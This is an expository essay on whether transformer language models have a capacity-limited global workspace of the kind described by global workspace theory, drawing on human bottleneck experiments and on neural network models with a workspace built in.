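# Limited capacity, competition and bottlenecks in transformer computation

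## Global workspace theory and the transformer in outline

Global workspace theory began in the 1980s as a psychological theory of consciousness and is now also one of the leading theories in neuroscience. It describes the mind as many specialised processes that run in parallel and unconsciously, together with a small workspace that they share. In this theory, a content becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and so becomes available to all the processes. The transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. Its inventors built it to translate text, without any theory of consciousness in mind.

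People compare the two anyway, because a transformer also has many components working in parallel and a few places where a lot of information must pass through limited capacity. The comparison became a subject of experiment when Gurnee and colleagues (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that something like a global workspace forms inside the company's language model Claude. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who have worked on the theory for decades, replied with a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They were enthusiastic about the parallels but careful about the differences.

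### The specialists and the blackboard

Global workspace theory tries to explain why an enormous, parallel and mostly unconscious nervous system produces a narrow, serial stream of consciousness. Baars, Geld and Kozma describe this contrast in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex* (2021). A person can recognise a face, parse a sentence and stay upright at the same time without noticing the work, but has to stop and think to subtract 17 from 43.

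The psychologist Bernard Baars took the idea of a global workspace from artificial intelligence. In *A cognitive theory of consciousness* (1988), he points to Hearsay, a speech recognition program from the 1970s. Sound alone often does not determine which words a speaker said, so Hearsay's designers gave it several specialist programs, including ones for acoustics, syntax and meaning, and a common memory through which these programs could share information. Computer scientists called such a memory a blackboard, or a global workspace.

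Baars uses the analogy of an auditorium full of experts who face a problem that none of them can solve alone. Each expert has a private jargon. Everyone can read the one large blackboard at the front, which is useful because nobody knows beforehand which expert will need a given message. The board cannot hold everything the experts want to write, so some compete for space and others work together to get a message written, with nobody assigning the work. The messages correspond to conscious contents and the experts to unconscious processes. In the terms still used today, the experts are modules (specialised processes that work in parallel and largely in isolation from each other), the board is the global workspace, and broadcast means making one content available to many modules at once.

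Baars acknowledges that this method is slow. It is worth using only for problems that no single module can handle. For example, Hearsay's designers later found a much better algorithm for the acoustic specialist, which let them drop the blackboard in a successor program, Harpy. Baars sees the same pattern in human skills, which take conscious effort at first but not after practice.

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, applied the blackboard model to the brain. Their modules are patches of cortex with mostly local connections. Their workspace consists of neurons with long axons that exchange signals with distant areas of the cortex. These neurons are scattered over many areas, more densely in some, such as the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, so the workspace has no single location. A workspace in a language model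 might likewise be a pattern spread over ordinary components rather than a separate component.

Five kinds of module connect to this workspace, handling perception, movement planning, long-term memory, evaluation and attention. Modules send signals up into the workspace, and workspace neurons send signals back down that amplify some modules and suppress others. Only one workspace representation can be active at a time, and it can sustain itself after the stimulus has gone.

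Dehaene and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulation of the Stroop task, in which a person has to name the ink colour of a mismatched colour word, such as GREEN printed in red. Their network had strong direct connections from words to names and weaker ones from ink colours to names. Naming the word took no workspace activity. When the reward switched to naming the ink, the network made a run of errors, the workspace units became active, and for about 30 trials their activity shifted from pattern to pattern. Then it settled on a pattern that amplified the colour units and suppressed the word units. With further practice the direct colour connections grew strong enough to do the task alone, and the workspace activity died away, much as Hearsay's blackboard had. The designers had built the workspace in by hand, so the simulation is evidence that such an arrangement can work, but not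 that brains have one. For evidence about brains they turned to imaging, which shows that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex are active in effortful tasks, become less active as the task becomes automatic, and become active again when something new comes up.

The core of the theory has hardly changed since Baars proposed it. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) restated it as the idea that, at any moment, a single coalition of processors sends its output to a workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the others. The limit is part of the theory because, for Baars, a message that all the processors must work with cannot contradict itself.

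Global workspace theory is a theory of conscious access, where a content is consciously accessed if it is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Researchers still dispute whether access is enough for subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect this question to dissolve once science has explained the processing. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, doubts that anyone can yet know that the theory holds for every possible mind.

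### One token's way through a transformer

To continue a text, software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A large language model then gives every token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for this task. The steps below follow *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

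We assume that each word in the example text "Ana put the kettle on the" is one token, and we trace the last token, the second "the".

**Embedding.** The model has a table with one learned vector, a list of numbers, for each token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the vector for "the". Both occurrences of "the" in the sentence get the same vector, so at this stage it contains almost no information about Ana or the kettle.

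**The residual stream.** That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps at each token position and that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out this way of picturing the machine. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A model stacks many layers on top of each other (GPT-3, a well-known model from 2020, has 96), and each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP. Their results go into the stream by plain addition:

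stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The residual stream at any layer is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added, and it does no computing itself. What one layer writes stays in the stream for all later layers unless some component writes its negative.

**Attention heads.** An attention head copies a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions to the present one. It computes a vector called the query from the stream at the present position. It also computes two vectors, a key and a value, from the stream at each position so far, including the present one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the weights add up to one. The head then adds up the values in proportion to their weights and writes the result into the present stream. In the example, a head might put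 most of its weight on "kettle" and so bring information about kettles into the stream of the second "the". A layer runs many heads in parallel, each on a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. Attention heads are the only parts of the transformer that carry information from one position to another.

**MLP layers.** The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feedforward layer) processes each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron detects some pattern in the stream and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, in proportion to its activity. Once the stream at the second "the" contains information from "kettle" and "put … on", a few such neurons could push it towards representing things that kettles stand on.

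**Unembedding and softmax.** After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one, converts these scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. In a three-token vocabulary, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

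**Sampling.** The software now draws one token according to these probabilities, or takes the most likely one. If it draws "stove", the text now has seven tokens. "Stove" enters at the bottom as an embedding, and the whole procedure starts again for the next word. The software passes only the token's identity back to the input, not the probabilities of the other candidates or the final state of the stream.

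### Many streams, no way back

The model has a separate residual stream for each token position, so a document of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 streams. They all go through the same layers with the same weights.

The layers at one position all read and write the same vector, the residual stream, but each position has its own stream. Gurnee and colleagues call the stream a shared memory, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as "globally shared". Both descriptions are right within a position but are easy to misread as applying across positions. The MLP at the second "the" has no access to the stream at "kettle", so information there can affect it only if an attention head has brought it over.

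The key-value cache exists because the heads depend on earlier positions. When "stove" arrives as the seventh token, the heads at its position need keys and values from the six positions before it. The model has already computed these, and they cannot have changed, because nothing flows from a later position to an earlier one. The software therefore stores them in the cache and computes only the new token's stream. The cache grows with every token. It saves work without changing the result, but it is also the only internal record of what the model has computed so far. The computation at "kettle" can affect "stove" only through stored keys and values or through the words of the text itself.

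Information in a transformer thus moves up through the layers and forward along the positions. The heads in layer 10 read the streams as layer 9 left them, at their own position and earlier ones. If layer 40 computes something at "kettle", layers 41 and above can use it at that position and all later ones, but layer 10 cannot use it at any position. A forward pass contains no loop, so information can return to the lower layers only through the sampled token, which the next pass takes as input.

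Recurrent loops sustain the workspace in the brain, which Dehaene and Naccache count among the main differences between Claude and a human being. They concede, however, that a stack of layers carries out steps in series, so depth might stand in for time, and that a model forms a loop through its own output as it goes on producing text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the broadcast they found takes place within a single forward pass, and that a transformer has no obviously separate input modules. In Baars's auditorium, the audience includes the experts who wrote the message, whereas the transformer layers that produced some content can read it only to the extent that it shows up in a sampled token. If a transformer does have a workspace, its audience is limited to higher layers, at the same position and later ones.

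That does not necessarily rule out a limited stage, and some parts of a transformer are certainly narrow or selective. The candidates for the limited stage that the theory describes are the width of the residual stream, the softmax that divides an attention head's weight among positions, the suppression of one representation by another inside a layer, the routing in mixture-of-experts models (which run only a few of many alternative sub-networks for each token), the single sampled token, and the small set of reportable representations that Gurnee and colleagues found in 2026.

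## Why the theory needs a capacity limit and winner-take-all access

Whether any of these bottlenecks in a transformer could be a workspace depends on what the capacity limit does in the theory. Because the workspace has limited capacity, most of what the modules produce never reaches it, and some process has to select what does.

### What the limit is for

In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) asked which features of the human workspace a machine would have to share, and approached the question partly by considering what a workspace is useful for. One use is to separate important information from unimportant. An animal has to settle on one course of action, however many interpretations of the scene its modules produce. If only a few contents reach the whole system, reaching it marks a content as one to act on.

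Another use is coherence. The standard example is binocular rivalry, in which an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, say a house to the left and a face to the right. The viewer sees the house for a while, then the face, then the house again, rather than a blend of the two.

A capacity limit would exclude contents whatever they were about, whereas a need for consistency excludes only contents that conflict, even when there is plenty of room. People can easily see a house next to a face, but they cannot see both in the same place. Binocular rivalry is therefore good evidence for competition but weaker evidence for a small capacity.

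In Baars's account, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini summarise it, contents compete for the workspace by their level of activation, which modules can raise by supporting the same content. A high level is not enough to keep a content there, because the modules that receive the broadcast must also send positive signals back. Baars added this requirement to explain why people stop noticing a thing that never changes. Attention also adds weight to contents, and some of it works unconsciously, so a person absorbed in one conversation may still catch an important remark in another.

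### Delays and misses in human experiments

The limit is supposed to explain why attending to one thing can make a person blind to another. Dehaene and Naccache cite an experiment on this effect, called inattentional blindness, that Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris published in 1999. Viewers watched a short film of people passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. Someone in a gorilla suit walked through the scene, and about half the viewers said afterwards that they had not noticed. The result doesn't show whether those viewers never saw the gorilla or saw it and forgot it at once, because they would have given the same answer either way.

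Experiments with precise timing narrow this down. In the attentional blink, people watch a rapid stream of images for two targets and often miss the second if it comes within 500 milliseconds of the first (Jacoby, Visser and colleagues, 2011, *No Evidence for Early Modulation of Evoked Responses in Primary Visual Cortex*). In the psychological refractory period, a person has to respond to each of two stimuli in quick succession, and the second response is delayed. The shorter the interval between the stimuli, the slower the second response, while the first hardly changes. In the usual explanation, set out in *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, perception and movement can overlap between the two tasks but choosing a response cannot, so the second choice has to wait for the first. *The Bottleneck of Central Processing* (2005) describes an earlier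 model by Mariano Sigman and Stanislas Dehaene that puts the bottleneck in the same place, between sensory processing and movement. They tested it on people who judged whether a number was larger or smaller than another.

Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2012), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying attentional blink and psychological refractory period*, tested whether the miss and the delay have the same cause by producing both in one experiment. Participants made a quick choice between two alternatives and also had to detect a visual target, while the researchers recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. On some trials people responded to the visual target late, and on others they missed it. Visual areas at the back of the brain processed the target in the same way on both kinds of trial, and even separated it from the distractors around it. The difference came more than 350 milliseconds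 after the target, in frontal cortex, where activity was delayed when people responded late and absent when they missed the target.

This is close to what the theory predicts. A visual module processed the missed target, but the result went no further. The same stimuli could lead to the target being seen or missed, depending on how the first task went on that trial.

*Dual task interference on early perceptual processing*, however, suggests that Marti and colleagues may have missed interference at earlier stages because their first task was easy and their second required only detection. It also adds evidence that central processing of a first target affects the perception of later ones. Other researchers had found weaker activity in the primary visual cortex during the attentional blink. Jacoby and colleagues used electrical recordings to test whether the blink changes the earliest responses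 there, and found no evidence of a change. Feedback from higher areas is therefore the more likely explanation of the weaker activity, which would still place the bottleneck at a late stage.

The assumption that everything passes through one bottleneck is harder to defend. *Concurrent brain responses to separate auditory and visual targets* reports an experiment in which 18 people tried to identify two targets in succession. When both were sounds or both were images, people did significantly worse on the second target at intervals of 100 and 300 milliseconds, and had recovered by 700. When one was a sound and the other an image, there was no significant blink at any interval. A single stage that takes one content at a time should have produced a blink there too. Hearing and vision may each have their own bottleneck, or a shared one may be able to take two easy targets if they are dissimilar.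 The blink itself may also have more than one component, since *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* presents evidence that it affects the detection and the discrimination of a target through separable brain processes.

The strictly serial picture also has a timing problem. *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference* describes recordings in which the brain processes for two tasks ran side by side for several hundred milliseconds. Beyond about 500 milliseconds, they began to interfere with each other. The first task's processes became shorter, and the second task's became longer or started later. A simple queue would have delayed the second task without shortening the first, so this looks more like mutual competition, which fits a workspace quite well.

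How many contents fit in the workspace depends on what one counts. Dehaene and Naccache write that the workspace can attend to only one representation at a time, but they also give three or four items as the usual estimate for human working memory. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued for a limit of about four when people cannot rehearse the items or group them into larger units. Both numbers could be right, because global workspace theorists allow that the brain can store an item without sustained activity and bring it back into the workspace when a task needs it. People would then be able to store about four items while only one is in the workspace at a time. A single representation can also have several parts, as when a person sees a table with four cups on it.

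### Ignition

In the neuronal version of the theory, a content enters the workspace with ignition, a sudden all-or-none amplification of activity. A stimulus below the threshold for ignition sets off only a brief wave of activity in specialised circuits. Above the threshold, the activity amplifies itself, spreads widely and lasts, and the workspace neurons that code for this content inhibit the other workspace neurons.

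Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, studied such a threshold with masking. People do not see a flashed image if a second image, the mask, follows it within about 50 milliseconds. They lengthened this interval in small steps and looked for brain responses that rose as abruptly as people's reports of seeing the first image.

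An abrupt rise in the average response is weaker evidence for ignition than it seems. If the average at the threshold is 50 on a scale of 100, every trial may have given about 50, or half may have given 0 and half 100. Only the second pattern would be all-or-none. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) made this point in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing independent of report* and designed their experiment around it, examining the spread of the responses as well as the average. If a stimulus ignites on some trials and not on others, the spread should be small for very faint stimuli, large near the threshold, and small again for strong ones.

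Twenty people listened to French vowels played at several levels of loudness in continuous noise, and rated the audibility of each vowel on a continuous scale. Near the threshold the ratings formed two clusters, one around 0 per cent audibility and one above 50 per cent, with few in between. Every participant's ratings varied most near the threshold. In electrical recordings from the scalp, the response grew gradually with loudness for the first 250 milliseconds. From about 250 to 700 milliseconds, a model in which each trial produces one of two kinds of response fitted the recordings better than a gradual one. When people reported hearing nothing, their brain activity in this later period stayed at about the level of trials without a vowel, however loud the vowel had been.

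The need to answer could have caused the two clusters, since an answer is itself a choice. So the same people also heard the vowels while doing unrelated tasks, and were asked only now and then what was on their minds. When asked, they named the sound 19 per cent of the time. The late brain response still fell into two clusters, and it predicted whether they would name the sound. The P300, a late brain wave, disappeared when people no longer had to judge the sounds, so it probably reflects the task of reporting rather than conscious access. The vowels also had to be louder to cross the threshold, as expected when attention is elsewhere.

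This is strong evidence that a sound gains access either completely or not at all. The experiment presented only one vowel at a time, so it doesn't show whether two contents compete. Threshold and competition need separate tests, and Dehaene and Naccache propose both for language models.

Ignition also differs from winner-take-all, in which the strongest candidate gets everything. If three candidates have strengths of 5, 4 and 1, their shares under winner-take-all are 100, 0 and 0 per cent. If shares are proportional to strength, they are 50, 40 and 10 per cent. A softmax gives 72, 27 and 1 per cent, which is a soft winner-take-all because the strongest candidate gets more than its proportional share but the others still get something. None of these rules has a threshold. With strengths of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a strict winner-take-all would still pick a winner, but in a system with ignition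 all three might be too weak to get in.

Some versions of the theory don't require access to the workspace to be all-or-none. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared consciousness to fame, which comes in degrees, and on this view a content may influence some processes and not others. Schwitzgebel mentions visual illusions that change which of two objects people call larger but not how far they open their fingers to grasp them. Speaking and grasping seem to rely on different information in these cases. Defenders of ignition can treat them as exceptions, or as modules exchanging information without the workspace. Schwitzgebel considers all-or-none ignition the dominant version of the theory, but he considers the question unsettled.

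### Three definitions

Several groups have turned the theory into lists of requirements so that it can be applied to machines. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up the best-known list, which has four indicators. In 2026, their group published another article on indicators of consciousness in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, and Butlin, Long, Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett restated the four indicators in their part of the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of replies by outside experts. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini list four conditions that they consider necessary and sufficient for consciousness if the theory is true. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (Tait, Rode and Bensemann, 2026) uses six markers, M1 to M6, and leaves open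 whether a workspace makes a system conscious.

| | Butlin and colleagues | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Tait and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised processes | Modules that do sophisticated work in parallel | Modules that work in parallel | Several independent processes that write to the workspace and several that read it (M2) |
| Limit | A workspace of limited capacity, and so a bottleneck | A bottleneck at the entrance, but no fixed size for the workspace | Only *k* items per update; admitting one excludes others (M4) |
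| Selection | Attention selects, and the current state of the workspace influences the choice | Contents compete; both the modules and the state of the workspace influence the outcome | A mechanism picks one item or a few and holds back the rest (M3); goals influence the choice (M6) |
| Broadcast | To all modules | To sufficiently many modules | Contents reach several processes and serve at least two functions (M1) |
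| Work on the contents | Successive selections orchestrate the modules in complex tasks | The workspace maintains and manipulates contents and makes them more coherent | Contents persist, and the system revises them selectively (M5) |

The largest disagreement is about the capacity limit. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require a bottleneck but reject the requirement that the workspace itself be bounded. They sketch an agent in which 50 items can enter a central workspace at each step, made up of the ten most salient perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans that score highest on importance, relevance and recency. This limits how many items enter at each step, but the workspace could hold any number.

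Tait and colleagues applied their markers to GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. They found at most partial evidence of a workspace in the bare models, and more evidence once tools and memory were attached. They rated capacity limitation "Weak" with high confidence, because nothing in the transformer's design admits only *k* items to a shared stage. They based their ratings of the bare models on the general design of transformers. The paper appeared in January 2026, before Gurnee and colleagues had looked for a workspace that arises in training.

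### Four conditions for a limited stage

What these lists require of the limited stage itself comes down to four conditions.

- **Scarcity.** The stage can hold fewer contents than are on offer. If the modules offer *n* contents and the stage holds *k*, then *k* is smaller than *n*.
- **Rivalry.** The entry of one content lowers the chance that another enters. Make content A stronger, leave B as it is, and B gets in less often.
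- **Common stage.** One and the same limited stage serves the whole system, which receives what wins.
- **State-dependent selection.** What the stage now holds influences what enters next. Offer the same contents to the stage in two different states, and different ones may get in.

None of these requires ignition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini see no reason why coherent action or efficient processing should depend on that kind of jump in neural activity, and a condition that excluded Dennett's version would settle an open dispute by definition. Rivalry as defined here can be soft, though a system with ignition and a single winner would meet the definition in its strongest form.

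The conditions are easy to confuse because they seem to occur together in humans, but in machines one often holds without another. Suppose ten security cameras share a cable that can carry a tenth of what they record, and an engineer has given each camera a fixed share of its capacity. Most of the recorded detail never arrives, so capacity is scarce, but there is no rivalry because what camera 3 sends has no effect on camera 7.

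A system made of many local contests can look very competitive up close without any winner reaching the whole system. If every class in a school elects a speaker, the candidates in each class are rivals, since a vote for one is a vote lost to another. But a school with thirty classes has thirty winners, and each class hears only its own speaker.

A document that all of a company's staff can read, and that can grow without end, is a common stage without scarcity because everybody's notes get in. A radio station that airs the loudest caller every minute has a scarce common stage and fierce competition for it. But if the choice never depends on what the last caller said, the selection is not state-dependent, and the station could broadcast all day without following a line of thought. Butlin and colleagues include the state of the workspace in their list because, in reasoning, later contents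 have to follow from earlier ones.

### Whether the limit is essential

The limit may only reflect how brains happen to work. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests that human brains need a selective clearing-house because more information would overload their other systems. An AI system with much higher capacity might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems at once without needing a special workspace.

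Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue for a similar view with a thought experiment. Human working memory holds perhaps seven items or fewer. If a person's working memory grew to hold ten thousand, it seems absurd that they would stop being conscious. They would instead be "superconscious", aware of vastly more. So a small workspace cannot be necessary for consciousness.

I think the thought experiment proves less than it seems to, because it does not specify how many contents the modules offer. If they offer a million, a workspace of ten thousand still leaves out 99 per cent of them, and contents still have to compete for limited space. If they offer only eight thousand, everything gets in without competing, and the system fails Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own condition that contents compete for entry. The example does show that the absolute number does not matter. But Butlin and colleagues'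 2023 indicator never depended on that number, since it required only that the workspace hold less than the combined capacity of the modules that feed it.

One argument for a capacity limit is efficiency. If 20 modules send messages to each other directly, they need 380 one-way connections, but if they all write to and read from one hub, they need only 40. Butlin, Long and colleagues gave a version of this argument in 2023 and added that a bottleneck forces a system to learn compact representations that several modules can use. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that an arbitrarily large workspace could have both advantages. They are right about the connections, because a hub of any size gives the same saving. The saving is therefore a reason to have a shared workspace, but not to limit its capacity.

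Consistency is a better argument. A stage with four contents has six pairs that might contradict each other, and a stage with ten thousand has almost 50 million, so keeping a large stage coherent takes a lot of work. A machine could still do it, but only by keeping out or removing contents that clash with what is already there, which is again rivalry and state-dependent selection. The need to act adds some similar pressure, because a body can only go one way at a time, although a system could also broadcast everything and choose only when it moves.

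Without any limit, the theory would also no longer explain much of what it was meant to explain. If every content were available to every process, nothing would separate conscious from unconscious processing, and there would be no reason to expect attentional blinks or delays. A defender of unlimited workspaces can coherently answer that everything in such a system would be conscious, but the human experiments don't support this view, since nobody has observed a person in that state.

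The capacity limit also matters as evidence. Butlin and colleagues distinguish a unified stream of accessible representations from a mere set of them. They imagine a model in which every such representation is widely usable, but some are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little influence on each other. Limited capacity, and competition that depends on what is already in the stream, are among the signs that would distinguish a stream from such a set. However, they suspect that many of the theory's architectural requirements are peculiar to humans, and they are not very concerned if a language model lacks some of them.

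Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can know the theory holds for every possible mind. The same doubt applies to the capacity limit, since no experiment on people can show what a very different system would need. It is easier to say that the theory itself needs competition for limited space, because most of its explanations depend on that competition, and a system without it would need a different theory. The exact size of the workspace, whether one item or four, is probably a fact about brains.

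### Why a finite size is not enough

Every machine is finite, so if any capacity limit counted, every machine would meet the requirement. A pocket calculator can display only so many digits, for example, but no one considers its display a global workspace. Tait and colleagues therefore rule out limits unrelated to a shared workspace, such as timeouts, queues and the truncation of long inputs. They also rule out cases in which the newest item simply replaces the oldest.

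The context window of a language model, the longest text it can process at once, shows why. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software around the model may cut off the oldest part. What stays depends on order, not on relevance or urgency, so the oldest sentence is removed even if it is more important than the later ones that stay.

The kind of limit the theory needs would behave differently under overload. The less relevant contents would drop out first, and raising or lowering the capacity would predictably change what gets lost. The limit would also have to force a choice between contents in ordinary use. A residual stream with ten thousand dimensions is finite, but it may still have room for everything the model needs to represent.

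## Models with a limited workspace built in

Some researchers have built systems around a limited workspace. The designer chooses how much the workspace holds, how contents get in and which modules receive them, so each system is an example of a deliberate attempt to meet the four conditions. Researchers can also run experiments on these systems that they can't run on a person, such as removing half the workspace and seeing what fails.

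### A contest for a single place

In *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, Blum and Blum (2021) reduced global workspace theory to a mathematical model, the Conscious Turing Machine. It has more than ten million processors, which are its modules, and a short-term memory that holds only one chunk of information. They limited the memory to one chunk mainly so that all the processors focus on the same thing, and partly to keep the model simple. Several chunks can still take turns in the memory, much as people may store about four items while only one is in the workspace.

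At every clock tick, each processor submits a chunk containing a short message and some numbers, including an intensity that reflects how important the processor rates the message. The chunks then compete in pairs in a knockout tournament. A chunk with intensity *a* beats a chunk with intensity *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). The winner moves up a level and carries the sum of both intensities. The chunk that reaches the top enters the short-term memory, and every processor receives it one tick later.

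If four chunks have intensities 3, 1, 2 and 2, the first beats the second with probability 3/4 and then carries their combined intensity of 4. The winner of the other match also carries 4, so the first chunk would win the final with probability 4/8. Its overall chance is 3/4 × 4/8 = 3/8, which is its share of the total intensity. If it starts against one of the 2s instead, its chance is 3/5 × 5/8, again 3/8. The starting place doesn't matter because winners carry the combined intensity. If they kept only their own, the first chunk would win 45 per cent of the time when it started against the 1 and 39 per cent when it started against a 2.

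Blum and Blum prove this for trees of any size, provided that each winner's strength is the sum of the strengths of the two chunks that met. They also show what can go wrong if a chunk's strength is instead the magnitude of its value, which can be negative to represent bad news. If chunks with values of +100 and −100 meet in the first round, the winner carries their sum, zero, and then loses to a chunk with a value of 2 or 4. Under this rule, someone who spots a ten-dollar bill just as another person picks it up would notice neither the find nor the loss.

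The machine strictly meets the first three conditions. Only one chunk out of millions gets in, and every processor receives it. Chunks compete because each one's chance of winning is its share of the total intensity. If the first chunk's intensity rises from 3 to 5, the third chunk's chance falls from 2/8 to 2/10, although nothing about the third chunk has changed. The competition is winner-take-all but probabilistic, so even the weakest of the four chunks wins one contest in eight on average. There is no threshold for entry, so the tree produces a winner even when every intensity is zero. An earlier paper on the machine, *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020), acknowledges that many human processes, unlike the machine's processors, cannot compete at all, including part of the visual system.

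State-dependent selection works only indirectly, because the contest itself does not depend on what the memory holds. A processor can respond to a broadcast by submitting an answer, and a learning algorithm in each processor raises its intensities if its chunks keep losing to less valuable ones. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024) gives the tree 24 levels, enough for about 17 million processors, and a chunk climbs one level per tick. An answer therefore reaches the memory only after two dozen other winners, all of which the processors submitted before they received the question. At ten ticks per second, the delay is about two and a half seconds.

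### Specialists that write to a few slots

Blum and Blum defined their machine only on paper, but Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks with a workspace, including some transformers, in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*. In an ordinary transformer, each position collects information directly from other positions. Goyal and colleagues replaced this exchange with a few memory slots, each holding one vector. They treated each position as a specialist that can exchange information with the others only through these slots. Each layer has two steps.

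**Write.** Each slot works like an attention head, with a query from its own present content and keys and values from the specialists:

new input to a slot = sum over specialists of softmax(query · key / √*d*) × value

Here *d* is the dimension of the key vectors. In the soft version, every specialist contributes, while in the strict version, called top-*k*, only the *k* specialists with the highest scores may write. With *k* = 2, for example, soft weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent become 73, 27 and 0. A gate then determines how much of the slot's old content stays.

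Each specialist then reads from the slots in the same way and adds the result to its state, even if it failed to write.

In one task, the network had to say whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle. The image was split into 256 patches, one per specialist, but the workspace had only eight slots. The version with a workspace learned faster and reached higher accuracy than an ordinary transformer.

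Selection here depends directly on the state of the workspace, because each slot's query comes from what the slot already contains. When Goyal and colleagues reset the slots at every layer, the network learned to answer questions about coloured shapes much more slowly.

A single shared workspace is harder to preserve when a network generates text, because information from later words must not reach earlier ones. Goyal and colleagues therefore keep a separate copy of the workspace for each position. In their language experiment, four modules at each position competed for two slots, so a text of a thousand tokens had a thousand small workspaces. Ordinary transformers present the same difficulty because they have a separate residual stream for each position.

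Softening the competition made little difference. When tracking a hidden object through a video, the network located it correctly 71.07 per cent of the time with top-*k* competition, 71.33 per cent with soft competition, and 70.83 per cent with ordinary attention and no workspace. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The task was also a weak test of scarcity, since the transformer received the video as only ten positions and the workspace had eight slots. In the language experiment, the strict version with *k* = 2 did best and the version without a workspace did worst.

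### Shrinking a workspace after training

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) removed workspace slots from trained agents. Each agent moved around a small grid world, saw two brief cues (a colour and a type of object), and had to report one of them early and the other late. Phua designed the agent so that the cues could reach its decisions only through the four slots of its workspace, and trained 20 agents to imitate a program that had access to the right answers.

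With all four slots, the agents gave both reports correctly in 99.5 per cent of trials. This fell to 28.1 per cent with two slots and to zero with none. Distracting inputs also pushed a cue out sooner when there were fewer slots. With four slots, a trace of the cue survived four distractors, but with two slots it was gone by the second distractor.

The agent with no slots could not answer because the slots were its only source of information, and removing any sole source would have the same effect. The result with two slots is more interesting, since there were only two cues and two slots could in principle hold them. However, Phua removed the slots after training and did not train any agents with two slots from the start. The part of the agent that chooses actions had learned to read four slots side by side, so some of the drop in performance may come from the mismatch with its training.

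Another of Phua's measurements supports this suspicion. In a smaller test with five agents, Phua tried to decode the stimulus from their internal states while they could not report it. This worked about equally well with one, two, three or four slots, and failed only with none. Phua loosely compares this sudden failure to ignition. But any channel that is the only route for some information would behave like this, because removing the last slot removes the route.

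These agents do not meet the rivalry condition. New information goes into the first empty slot, and when all the slots are full it overwrites a fixed one, regardless of how important the new or old information is. Phua states that the experiment tests limited capacity and broadcast, not competition for access.

The workspace was also fragile. Random noise with a standard deviation only 4 per cent of the normal signal's lowered accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent, so a workspace can spread errors as well as information. But not every workspace is this fragile. A second family of agents, with an added module for monitoring the agent's own state, withstood more than ten times as much noise, even when Phua switched that module off.

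### The limit or the channel

A system with a workspace can do well because the workspace is limited, or simply because its modules can share information. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a system that adds by counting. One module reads in a digit, another increases it by one, and a third outputs the answer. All three connect to a workspace of ten numbers. To compute 4 + 3, the system reads in the 3, applies the increment four times and then outputs the result. A small recurrent network, the router, controls the order by giving the three modules weights that sum to one at each step.

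The router learned the right sequence. With a hand-built increment module and digits in a simple code, the system got every sum right, and with handwritten digits and a learned increment module it reached 90.0 per cent accuracy. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen then tested the simpler system on numbers of increments left out of training, and it did better than a transformer and a standard recurrent network in all but one condition.

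It is doubtful that the workspace explains these results. The designers gave the simpler system a working increment module, while the two systems it was compared with had to learn addition from examples. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen also never varied the size of the workspace. The modules do not really compete either, because the router directs them using only the number of increments to perform, without access to the contents of the modules or the workspace.

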